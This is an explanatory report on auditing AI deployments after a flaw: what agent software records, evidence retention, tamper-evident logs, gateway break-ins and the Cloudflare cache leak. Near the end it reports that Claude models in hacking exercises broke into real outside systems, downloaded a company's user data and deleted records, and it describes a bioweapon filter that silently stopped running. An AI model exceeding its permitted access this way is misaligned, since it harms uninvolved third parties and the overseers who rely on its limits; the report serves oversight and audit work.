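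| Knowledge and recall | Memory files, a user profile and a search index | Exactly which of these the model had received at a given moment |
| Communication | Messages with times, some sender details and uploaded files | Network traffic, which the study left out |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls matched to their results; runs of scheduled tasks | Runtime logs older than 24 hours; some records of delegated tasks |

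Session transcripts were the richest source, because one file holds messages, reasoning and tool calls. They are also hard to lose by accident, since OpenClaw renames the transcript and leaves it on the disk when a user deletes a session.

The runtime logs are much easier to lose. OpenClaw deletes those older than 24 hours when the program starts or when somebody changes the logging settings. An auditor who restarts the assistant to inspect it could therefore destroy evidence, and should copy the disk first. In the experiments, these logs listed the tools available to the model, which an auditor needs to know to establish what the agent could have done. A report stored with the session data also contained this information, but it did not persist reliably.

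The assembled input is probably the most serious loss for a later audit. OpenClaw builds it from the system prompt, memory files and conversation, but does not store the result. Gruber and Hilgert could approximate it from backups and from the agent's own file edits in the transcript. That method misses any changes a user made to memory files by hand. An auditor could not use it to establish with certainty that an input exceeded a certain length or contained a particular sentence.

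The reasoning trace is incomplete for a different reason. OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends, and the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries and an encrypted form of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research showing that models' written reasoning often omits cues that shaped their answers. An auditor can use a trace to decide what to check next, but should confirm what it suggests against the inputs and tool calls.

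When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties, so the same request could leave different evidence. A search of hundreds of deployments for new scheduled tasks would miss every case where OpenClaw edited the file instead. Configuration files and directory layouts stayed the same across runs, so searches based on them should be more dependable.

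When OpenClaw delegates work to a second agent, that agent's transcript labels the first agent's instructions as user messages. An auditor who mistakes these for human requests could blame a person for something only the first agent asked for.

Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of one program on one operating system and did not test how long the evidence lasts. Other software may keep less. They compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. Researchers in that study had recovered no reasoning traces and no structured records of tool calls. AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging.

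### How fast evidence disappears, and who holds the rest

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in *order of volatility*, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent for AI systems, with nine layers ordered from most to least volatile.

| Layer | Evidence | What recovery depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, with calculations in progress | Instruments installed before the incident |
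| 2 | The assembled input | Logging or interception by the serving software |
| 3 | Requests and tool calls in transit | Network capture running at the time |
| 4 | Ordinary memory of the server and the agent software | A copy of the memory, which current tools interpret poorly |
| 5 | Serving logs | Whether logging was on |
| 6 | Stores of documents for retrieval | A copy from the right date, since the contents change |
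| 7 | Saved tool calls and agent memory | Whether the agent software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights | Access to whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Access to the original developer |

An investigator who arrives while the system is still running can work down this list. But an audit of a shared flaw usually starts weeks later, when the first four layers are gone and the auditor can learn about them only from copies in the logs. The order is therefore most useful to the people who design the logging, who could, for example, have the serving software save each assembled input before the request ends.

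Weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of why a model misbehaved, but they usually stay with the provider, out of reach of the organisation that first notices the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the volatility–reachability inversion.

The provider may hold the only copy of evidence that bears on every deployment, so if it discards an old model version, no deployer can have that version examined. Each deployer may also hold the only record of what its own documents and tools contributed. An auditor therefore has to ask the provider and every deployer to stop deleting evidence, even those that have noticed nothing wrong.

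### A safeguard that failed without leaving a record

Anthropic uses *blocking classifiers*, which are filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters failed to run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without screening that could have stopped someone seeking such a weapon.

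The cause was a single flag, intended for internal use, that the contractor traffic also carried. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have alerted reviewers to suspicious traffic. Anyone who checked only the safeguard's own records would have seen eleven months without alerts from these platforms, as if nobody there had asked for anything dangerous.

Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, however, and described its review of them in a risk report in August 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message a person had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to obtain dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random. They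 found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is fairly reassuring, but the model screened what people wrote, so it could have missed a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely. It also revised its February risk assessment, which had not covered the feedback platforms.

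The safeguard field in the sample log entry guards against this type of failure by recording that the filter ran and that blocking was on, even when the filter found nothing. If a system logs only the requests it blocks, a filter that is switched off looks the same as one with nothing to catch. A separate component should write the record, so that the setting that disables the filter cannot also disable the logging. The operator can then compare the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of filter decisions. On the contractor platforms, that comparison would have shown millions of exchanges and no decisions.

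Old transcripts also helped Anthropic correct an incomplete search. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff discovered that the scan had missed some tests with internet access, including one with a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. If it had kept transcripts for only 30 days, it would have had no January records to search.

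The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites the first of these scans as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour promptly, because it had the transcripts all along but searched them only after events at OpenAI prompted it to. Anthropic's goal, according to the risk report, is to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for problems. thezvi says Anthropic is not close to meeting all of its goals in this area and that its monitoring does not yet cover every employee.

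### How long to keep the records

A retention period determines how much of an exposure window an auditor can still examine. Suppose that the flaw was active for *W* days, that somebody recognised the problem *g* days after the repair, and that deployers keep logs for *R* days. If all deletion stops on the day of recognition, the share of the window that the logs still cover is

(R − g) / W,

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1. In the hospital's case the flaw was active for 14 days, from 1 to 15 March. If the provider realises on 10 April that text leaked, 26 days have passed since the repair. With 30-day retention, only 4 of the 14 days survive, or 29%. Every further day of delay costs another 7% of the window, and by 14 April nothing is left. With 60-day retention, the auditor would still have all of it.

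If a flaw is still active when somebody finds it, *g* is zero. Keeping the contractor transcripts for only 30 days would have preserved about 9% of the eleven months.

Thirty days is nonetheless a common choice. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement, in which developers extend the default period when an incident needs further investigation. That works for incidents that somebody notices quickly. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the start wherever an incident is more likely or would do more harm, which is more useful for a flaw that goes unnoticed for months. Their examples are agents that help with financial decisions, make purchases through a user's account or view content about weapons.

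Plain-text logs take up a manageable amount of space, although Ezell and colleagues give storage as one reason for short retention. At 10,000 tokens per exchange and about 4 bytes per token, 133 million exchanges would take up 5.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Agent logs need more space because agents typically send the accumulated context to the model again at every step. A task with 200 steps and an average input of 100,000 tokens per step comes to 80 megabytes, so a million such tasks would fill 80 terabytes. The deployer can greatly reduce this by storing each piece of text once and listing in each log entry which pieces the model received. This also works for retrieved documents if the deployer keeps their old versions.

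Protecting privacy can conflict with keeping the records an audit needs. Prompts may contain medical histories or trade secrets, so anyone who breaks into a large archive of them can do harm. Removing names before storage reduces this risk, but it can also remove evidence. If a hospital's log blanked out every name and diagnosis, an auditor could not recognise one patient's details in another patient's letter. Replacing each name with a consistent code would let the auditor match them, but a detailed medical history can identify someone even without a name.

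Some business customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the provider does not normally store their prompts and outputs. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible. They suggest that providers restrict who qualifies, which could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as deliberate misuse.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. By default no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in cases such as an automated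 warning, and every access is recorded. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

Business customers objected, and within three months Anthropic partly relaxed the requirement, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Organisations that Anthropic has approved can now use its Fable models without data retention, while others must still turn it on. They do so separately for each workspace, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. An auditor may therefore find that one department of a company has a month of records at the provider and another has none.

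Two of the proposed compromises would affect a later audit differently. According to CX Today, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing monitors requests for safety problems without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. That may catch misuse the system can already detect, but it leaves no text to search when someone later discovers a flaw nobody was looking for. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, customers keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. The text survives, but an auditor may have to request it from hundreds of organisations.

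Even under zero data retention, a deployer can usually save its own prompts and the replies it receives. It cannot save details it never sees, such as which of the provider's machines handled a request or what the provider's filters decided. The provider could keep those details for a year or more, along with times, input lengths and version numbers, while the deployer keeps the text. In the hospital's case, the provider could then identify every pair of long inputs that were on the same machine at the same time, and the hospital could check the letters. This would not work for a flaw that depends on the wording of an input, because the provider could not identify the affected requests. Every deployer would have to search its own text.

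## Showing that the records are complete and unaltered

If the provider keeps the times and the hospital keeps the text, the auditor must rely on two organisations that may both prefer to find no leak. Either could edit or delete entries before handing them over. An intruder could do the same, and a bug could drop entries. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the records were complete to begin with and that nobody changed them later. *Tamper-evident logs* largely solve the problem of later changes, because they let the auditor detect edits and deletions without trusting the keeper. They do little to show that the records were originally complete, so the auditor also needs records that somebody else kept.

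### Hash chains

Even a tiny change to a log entry gives it a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two entries with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each new hash also covers the one before it. If xᵢ is the *i*-th entry and H is the hash function, the logging software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(xᵢ)),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Suppose that someone at the hospital removes the biopsy result from entry 58213. That changes the entry's own hash, and with it every later hash in the chain. An auditor who has a copy of the latest hash from before the edit can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

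The auditor must get that copy from a source outside the hospital's control, because anyone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute all the hashes after it to produce a valid chain.

Hash chains are also slow to check. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* explains that an auditor has to work through every link between an old entry and the latest hash to connect the two. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that this would take about 800 MB of data for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, compared with 3 KB for the paper's own design.

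### Merkle trees

That design builds on the *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates it with a log of four records. The software first hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash is left:

- a = H(x₁), b = H(x₂), c = H(x₃), d = H(x₄)
- e = H(a ‖ b), f = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(e ‖ f)

The last hash, called the *root*, depends on every entry. To prove that x₃ is in the log, the keeper sends x₃ with d and e. The auditor computes c from x₃, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f, and compares the result with the root that the keeper published earlier. This is called an *inclusion proof*. The proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In a hash chain of the same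 length, proving that an average entry is included would take about half a million hashes, or 17 MB.

An auditor also has to check that the keeper has only added to the log since publishing an earlier root. Suppose the log has grown from four entries to eight. The keeper sends a *consistency proof*, which in this case is a single hash, k, combining entries 5 to 8. The auditor checks that H(old root ‖ k) equals the new root. If it does, the new log begins with the same four entries as the old one. A consistency proof usually takes more than one hash, because the old size is rarely a power of two. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for packaging both kinds of proof, gives an example that needs six hashes to link a log of 20 entries to its later state with 104.

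None of this takes much computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. The contractor platforms whose bioweapon filters failed to run averaged fewer than five exchanges per second.

A tamper-evident log does not have to keep everything forever. Crosby and Wallach describe a way for the log's keeper to delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. A log can also hold just the hash of each entry, with the text stored elsewhere. The hash then proves that the text of any letter the hospital kept is the original, and the log still proves that an entry existed for a letter deleted after 60 days.

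### Publishing the root to witnesses

A Merkle tree has the same weakness as a hash chain, in that a keeper who has shown nobody the root can rebuild the whole tree. The keeper therefore signs each new root and sends it to outside parties at regular intervals. The interval limits how much anyone can rewrite undetected. If the hospital publishes a root every hour on the hour, an intruder who takes over the logging machine at 14:50 can alter only the entries made since 14:00 without detection.

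A dishonest keeper could also maintain two versions of the log, showing one to the hospital and the other to a regulator. Each version would pass every consistency check against its own earlier roots. Exposing this *split view* requires comparing the roots that different people have received. *Witnesses* make the comparison routine. A witness stores the last root it received, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and adds its own signature if the proof is valid.

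Sigsum (2022), a project that develops transparency logs, points out that a witness's first signature is trivial because the witness has no earlier root to compare. Later signatures mean only that nobody has presented a conflicting version to that particular witness. An auditor should therefore require signatures from several independent witnesses. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, two conflicting versions would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

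Hundreds of deployers could share one set of witnesses. Every hour, the provider could enter the latest root from each of 400 deployments into one common log, and the witnesses would check only that log. After a year the common log would have about 3.5 million entries, which would add 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, to an inclusion proof. Witnesses would see hashes, not patients' data, although the number of entries might still reveal how busy a service was.

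Suppliers can use the same method for statements about their software. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, another internet standard from June 2026, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a service that checks who signed a statement, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The statement could be a software bill of materials or a judgement that a product is "not affected" by a flaw. An auditor could then see what a supplier had declared in March, even if the supplier had since replaced it.

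But somebody has to set all this up before the incident. An auditor who arrives on 10 April and computes a root for the hospital's log can prove that nobody has changed it since 10 April, but can't tell whether anyone changed it in March. Someone also has to check the log because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, tampering will go undetected if nobody ever does.

### What an intact log does not prove

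These proofs show that the log still contains what somebody put into it, but an entry may have been false from the start. For example, a machine's clock may be wrong, or the software may copy its version number from an outdated settings file. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant can insert garbage. Birkholz and colleagues accept that their system does not stop dishonest or compromised suppliers from making false statements, but they argue that a permanent record makes it easier to hold those suppliers to account.

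An event that was never logged is harder to deal with, because it leaves no record to check. For example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let users open files without creating an audit entry. Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, found it by accident on 4 July 2025. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he could also trigger it on purpose with any file by asking Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it. A departing employee could have used this method to read confidential files unnoticed, and an employee who preferred summaries without links might have bypassed the log unintentionally.

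Microsoft's replies, which Pistachio quotes, confirm that there was a flaw. Microsoft rated it "important" but declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because it would install the repair automatically and customers did not have to do anything to stay protected. That reason applies only to future use of Copilot. Customers also needed Microsoft to tell them that their old records were incomplete, because they could not have discovered this from their settings. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot logging needs no further configuration once a customer has enabled auditing.

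Pistachio later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. An auditor should therefore be wary of any Copilot audit log from at least mid-2024 until the repair on 17 August 2025. A Merkle tree over such a log would have passed every check, because nobody had altered or deleted anything.

Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the gap was in the contents of the audit events, which suggests that an event existed but did not identify the file. If so, an auditor could list the Copilot interactions with no file recorded and examine them more closely. Many would be ordinary questions for which Copilot opened no file, so the list would show where file accesses might be missing but not how many were.

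### Comparing the log with other records

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect missing entries. The sample entry in the hospital's log is number 58213 and follows 58212, so if somebody later deletes 58212, the gap is visible. The software must assign the number when the request arrives, because if it waits until it writes the entry, a request that it never logs leaves no gap. If several machines share the work, each can keep its own count. The auditor also needs each machine's final count to detect entries missing from the end of the log.

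Another remedy is to give the other party a receipt. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and the log operator's failure to supply one is evidence of a fault. A provider could issue similar receipts for model outputs. But a faulty service might omit both the log entry and the receipt, so the recipient's software would have to reject any reply without one. Recipients who want to hide a request can also discard their receipts.

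Even without sequence numbers or receipts, an auditor can often compare the activity log with records kept for other reasons. Suppose the hospital's log for the two weeks when the flaw was active contains 6,000 requests, each using its own network connection, and 4,130 lookups in the pharmacy's medication database.

| Independent record | Kept by | Independent count | Activity log's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
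| Billed requests | Model provider | 6,180 | 6,000 |
| Connections to the provider | Hospital's network team | 6,195 | 6,000 |
| Medication lookups | Pharmacy | 4,250 | 4,130 |

The bill shows that 180 requests are missing from the log. The 15 extra connections may be failed attempts that the provider did not charge for. The auditor should then match individual records by time, because totals can agree by chance if the log lacks some entries and contains others twice. If all 180 missing requests fall between 2 and 3 a.m. on 8 March, the logging service was probably down for that hour. The pharmacy's records can show which patients' medication the assistant looked up during the gap, but nothing in the table shows what the model wrote.

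This comparison depends on the records being independent. If the provider calculates its bill from the same log, a request missing from the log will also be missing from the bill. In the Copilot case, customers had little to compare because, as Pistachio explains, the audit log is designed to contain a Copilot record instead of the ordinary file-access record when Copilot opens a file for someone. If the file store had recorded the access separately, customers could have noticed the missing Copilot records.

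### When an attacker controls the machine that writes the log

LiteLLM is a popular open-source *gateway*, a program that passes an organisation's requests to models from different providers. All the traffic goes through it, so it is a natural place to keep the activity log. It also holds the organisation's provider keys, which makes it attractive to attackers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. On such a gateway, a log entry may correctly record that somebody used the master key but not identify who it was. Shriki also found that a logged-in user could use a feature intended for custom safeguards to run any code on the machine with full administrator rights.

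*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated. The attacker probably got in through known flaws in the exposed gateway. Code running under the gateway process read its environment settings, which contained provider keys, the master key and the database password. The attacker later used that password to copy LiteLLM's tables of models and access keys, and also installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

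Microsoft reconstructed this mainly from traces outside the gateway's own log:

- **Process ancestry:** the gateway had started command shells and Python programs, which it has no reason to do when it is only passing on requests.
- **Command lines:** the recorded commands included reading the gateway's settings and querying the database tables that hold keys.
- **File changes:** the attacker had added a login key to a service account, hidden programs in temporary folders, and removed rival miners from the list of scheduled tasks.
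- **Network callbacks:** the machine repeatedly contacted addresses that the attacker controlled.

Security software typically sends such records to a separate server as events happen, so an attacker who takes over the machine may be able to stop new reports but cannot take back those already sent. No single trace is conclusive, because an administrator might have a good reason to run any one of these commands. Microsoft gives more weight to combinations of traces, and it published search queries that other deployers can run on their own records.

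These traces had gaps too. In a related attack on RAGFlow, a program for searching documents, the attacker's code ran inside the application's own process, so Microsoft could not determine which flaw the attacker had used. In a third attack, on the workflow program Kestra, the attacker fed a downloaded script directly into a command shell, leaving no script file behind.

Microsoft does not mention any tampering with the LiteLLM gateway's log. But someone who can run commands as the gateway may be able to add false entries or switch logging off, and a Merkle tree would preserve the false entries. Crosby and Wallach discuss a weaker protection called *forward integrity*, which covers only events logged before the attacker took over. An auditor should therefore date the break-in as early as the evidence allows. At RAGFlow, suspicious probing came several days before the first code execution.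 Entries from before the estimated break-in date are reliable if an outside party already held a Merkle root that covered them, while later entries need support from other records.

Some harmful requests never pass through the gateway. A thief can use a stolen provider key from any computer, and then only the provider's usage records show the requests. This was a concern in October 2026, when an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM itself. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project had accidentally published an internal key in May and removed the file, but never revoked the key. The attacker used it to gain control of the project's code repositories. People downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker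 was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could access.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) identifies Python startup hooks as part of the attack. These hooks run whenever Python starts, so malicious code can act before the gateway has logged anything. A public log of LiteLLM's releases would have preserved the compromised release's hash and date, which an auditor could use to find the deployments that installed it. The log might not have prevented the attack, because someone who controls a project may be able to publish and sign a release just as its developers do.

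### Custody of evidence that keeps changing

Once the auditor has collected the records, the *chain of custody* documents who has handled them and how. The procedure is well established for a file that does not change, such as a copy of a model's weights. The auditor computes a hash of the file when collecting it, stores the file where nobody can alter it, and records every transfer.

Retrieval stores and agent memories are harder because they change during use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend freezing dated copies of the store, the logs and the configuration, and accepting that each copy shows a single moment. The hospital should pause updates during copying, because a copy that takes an hour may otherwise mix documents that were never in the store together. The copy should include the search index and its settings, because re-indexing the same documents can change which ones the system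 retrieves. The hospital can then compute a Merkle root over the whole copy and send it to the provider and the regulator on the same day. If the auditor later needs to show one document in court, an inclusion proof can show that it was in the copy without revealing the other documents.

A copy from 10 April still does not show what the store contained on 9 March. Suppose the store now has version 16 of the discharge guideline, but the log entry lists version 14. The hospital may be able to find version 14 in a backup. If the log entry also contains that document's hash, the auditor can confirm that the backup copy is exactly what the system retrieved. If the entry has only the version number, the auditor cannot rule out that somebody edited the text without changing the number.

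Even questioning an agent about the incident may change its memory, because the agent may save the conversation. Investigators should therefore copy the memory first and question the agent using a second copy, leaving the original untouched.

Custody also depends on which evidence each party can access. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial firm, the provider signs a copy of the weights and the firm freezes its retrieval store, but the regulator can preserve only transcripts and the version names it was given. The regulator then learns that the provider has updated the model. The regulator's transcripts may be intact, but it cannot verify which model produced them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard custody of changing evidence as an unsolved problem, partly because even a well-preserved system may not behave the same way twice.

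## Searching the records for events in which the flaw took effect

Once the auditor has trustworthy records, they can look for affected events. Some flaws take effect under an exact condition, such as an input above a certain length, and a simple query finds every request that met it. Other flaws show up only as a kind of behaviour, such as an agent breaking into a system it had no permission to use. Somebody then has to judge each case, and since every judge makes mistakes, the auditor also needs to measure how many affected events the search missed.

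### An exact trigger: the Cloudflare leak

The leak in the hospital example closely resembles a real one, which Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) disclosed on 26 October. Cloudflare runs data centres worldwide and rents out access to open models through a service called Workers AI. From 27 August to 9 September 2026, some customers who sent very long prompts to one of these models, GLM-5.3, got back text from other customers' requests.

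The text came from the *KV cache*. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses whenever it writes another token. Serving software stores them in the AI chips' memory so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. As Cornelißen explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), serving software usually doesn't erase this memory between requests, because erasing takes time. One customer's prompt therefore stays there, as keys and values, until another request overwrites it.

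Cloudflare splits the work between two groups of machines. The first group reads the prompt and fills the cache, a step called *prefill*. The cache then travels over the network to the second group, which writes the reply, a step called *decode*. According to Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, one reason for the split is that engineers can tune each group for its own task.

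Cloudflare offered GLM-5.3 with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280. It knew about the mismatch before the launch and expected SGLang, its serving software, to reject any prompt that did not fit. Its tests checked status codes and speed, but not whether the answers made sense. A bug in SGLang then did the rest:

1. A customer sends a prompt of, say, 700,000 tokens.
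2. SGLang marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
3. A later check looks at whether the request has finished, but not at whether SGLang rejected it, so the request carries on.
4. The prefill machine writes one *page*, a small block of cache memory.
5. The decode machine reads every page set aside for the 700,000 tokens. All the other pages still hold leftovers from earlier requests.
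6. The model writes a fluent reply based on those leftovers, and the customer receives it with the code for success.

Gadi Evron, a security researcher at Knostic, reported the leak late on 8 September. The next day, according to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes Cloudflare's post at length, Cloudflare reproduced the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident. It withdrew the model at 14:00 and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched SGLang. Cloudflare later counted 155 affected responses, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens.

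Every request in which SGLang replaced an overlong prompt with a placeholder appeared to succeed, so a search for error messages would have found none of them. A search by prompt length finds them all without using any customer's text, so a provider that kept only times, lengths and version numbers could have done it. This works only if the log records the length of the original prompt. If the log records the length after the substitution, the longest prompts on the service will appear to be the shortest.

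A count by length is exact only if every prompt over the limit caused a leak and no shorter prompt did. The first condition probably holds with few exceptions. The unwritten pages might be empty just after a restart, for example, or they might contain only the same customer's previous request. An auditor can settle such cases by reading the replies, which is easy because there are only 155. The second condition is less certain, because SGLang's developers have since described a related problem that does not depend on length.

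### Whose text leaked

The 155 responses that contained someone else's text could have leaked text from fewer than 155 customers, or from many more. The memory set aside for a 700,000-token prompt could hold the remains of 70 earlier prompts of 10,000 tokens each, or of a single long document. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how compressing the cache and the weights fits more requests onto the same hardware. This also means that leftover data from more customers can be in memory at once. But a reply is far shorter than the material the model read, so most of the leftover data would never have reached the recipient.

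To identify the sources directly, an auditor would need a record of which request last wrote each page of memory, which serving software has little reason to keep. The auditor could instead compare each of the 155 replies with the prompts that the same machines handled shortly before. That requires the full text of both. Names and account numbers are likely to be more useful for matching than whole sentences, because a model may have paraphrased or blended what it read. The auditor would also have to see many customers' prompts to find the few that leaked.

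Only some customers can find evidence of the leak in their own logs. A customer who received a leaked reply can search its log for prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. A customer whose text leaked has nothing to search for, because its own request may have been short and the reply correct. Only Cloudflare could tell these customers that their text had leaked. Digital Matters and Cornelißen both point out that Cloudflare's post does not mention contacting those affected. On the day of the repair, the public status page reported only "increased errors".

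Cloudflare also found no evidence of deliberate exploitation. Cornelißen reports that it based this finding on the affected requests looking like normal use of a model with a long context window. This test is sensible because an attacker trying to collect strangers' text would probably send many oversized prompts, padded with filler, from a few accounts, and 155 requests are few enough to check individually for that pattern. But an attacker could also pad the prompts with real documents. An attacker could have known about the bug, too, because another SGLang user had reported it publicly on 6 July, seven weeks before the launch, although that report described the output as garbage and did not recognise it as other people's data. The finding also doesn't cover what ordinary recipients did with the text they received by accident.

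### Other organisations that run SGLang

The same bug could have leaked data wherever SGLang ran prefill and decode on separate servers and used Mooncake, NIXL or MORI to transfer the cache between them. According to the SGLang developers' post, which Cornelißen summarises, single-server deployments without such a transfer were not exposed.

The affected requests are those with prompts longer than the prefill cache but within the context window, so each operator has to search with its own threshold. An auditor who asked all these operators to search for prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, the size of Cloudflare's cache, would miss most of the leaks. For example, if another operator offers a context window of 262,144 tokens and its cache holds 180,000, its affected requests are those between the two figures. A search for prompts over 681,280 tokens would find none of them, because the service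 accepts no prompt that long. SGLang writes the size of the cache to its log at startup, so an operator that kept those logs can work out its threshold. It has to do so separately for each period, since the size can change with the weights, their quantisation or how the operator divides the model among chips.

The related problem is harder to search for. If a customer cancels a request while the prefill machine is still sending its cache, the last of the data can arrive after SGLang has reassigned the memory to another customer's request. The second customer's reply may then draw on the first customer's prompt. To find such cases, an auditor would need to know which requests ended mid-transfer and which requests received their memory next. Prompts of any length can trigger the problem, so Cloudflare's 155 responses, all to oversized prompts, would not include any such leaks involving shorter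 prompts.

Default configurations have had this second problem since early 2025. Version 0.5.21 protects deployments that use Mooncake or NIXL, those that use MORI need version 0.5.22, released on 19 October 2026, and some corrections arrive only with 0.5.23. An operator that was exposed for that whole period and kept logs for 30 days could search about a twentieth of it. SGLang can also compare a checksum of the cache before and after each transfer, and if the operator logs the mismatches, later auditors could have a list of bad transfers. This option is off by default because it slows the service, and it does not yet work with every type of model.

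No other operator seems to have published a count like Cloudflare's. NEAR AI, which also runs SGLang, published a *Security Incident Report* (2026) about a different flaw, which an intruder used to run code on one of its servers. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and could have watched requests as the server processed them on 8 November. The auditor can list the requests that passed through the server that day, but no query can narrow the list to those the intruder saw, because nothing about a request determines whether the intruder looked at it.

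### When someone has to judge: Anthropic's transcript review

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude was taking part in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and in each incident it attacked systems unrelated to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records.

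To find these incidents, a reviewer has to work out from context whether the machine the model was acting on belonged to the exercise. A simple search for forbidden commands could not find them, because the exercise required the model to use the same commands against its intended target. The transcripts are also very long, with each run lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it discovered the real company, so a reviewer who sampled only the first few hundred would have seen an ordinary exercise.

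Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident from January. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and they overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The incident's transcript was in that set, so even a perfect reviewer would not have been given it to review. In that test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, tried and failed to abort the task, and eventually broken into a stranger's machine.

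The wider search that followed covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It had two stages. The first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, so it depended less on anyone's belief about how a test had been set up. This stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these in the second stage, which would have taken a person almost 400 working years at five minutes per transcript.

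This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is useful evidence, but four cases are too few to measure how reliably the search finds such incidents. A search that catches only half of them would still catch all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, and all of them came from tests built by the same outside partner. An incident in a different kind of test might have been harder to recognise.

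### The arithmetic of a staged search

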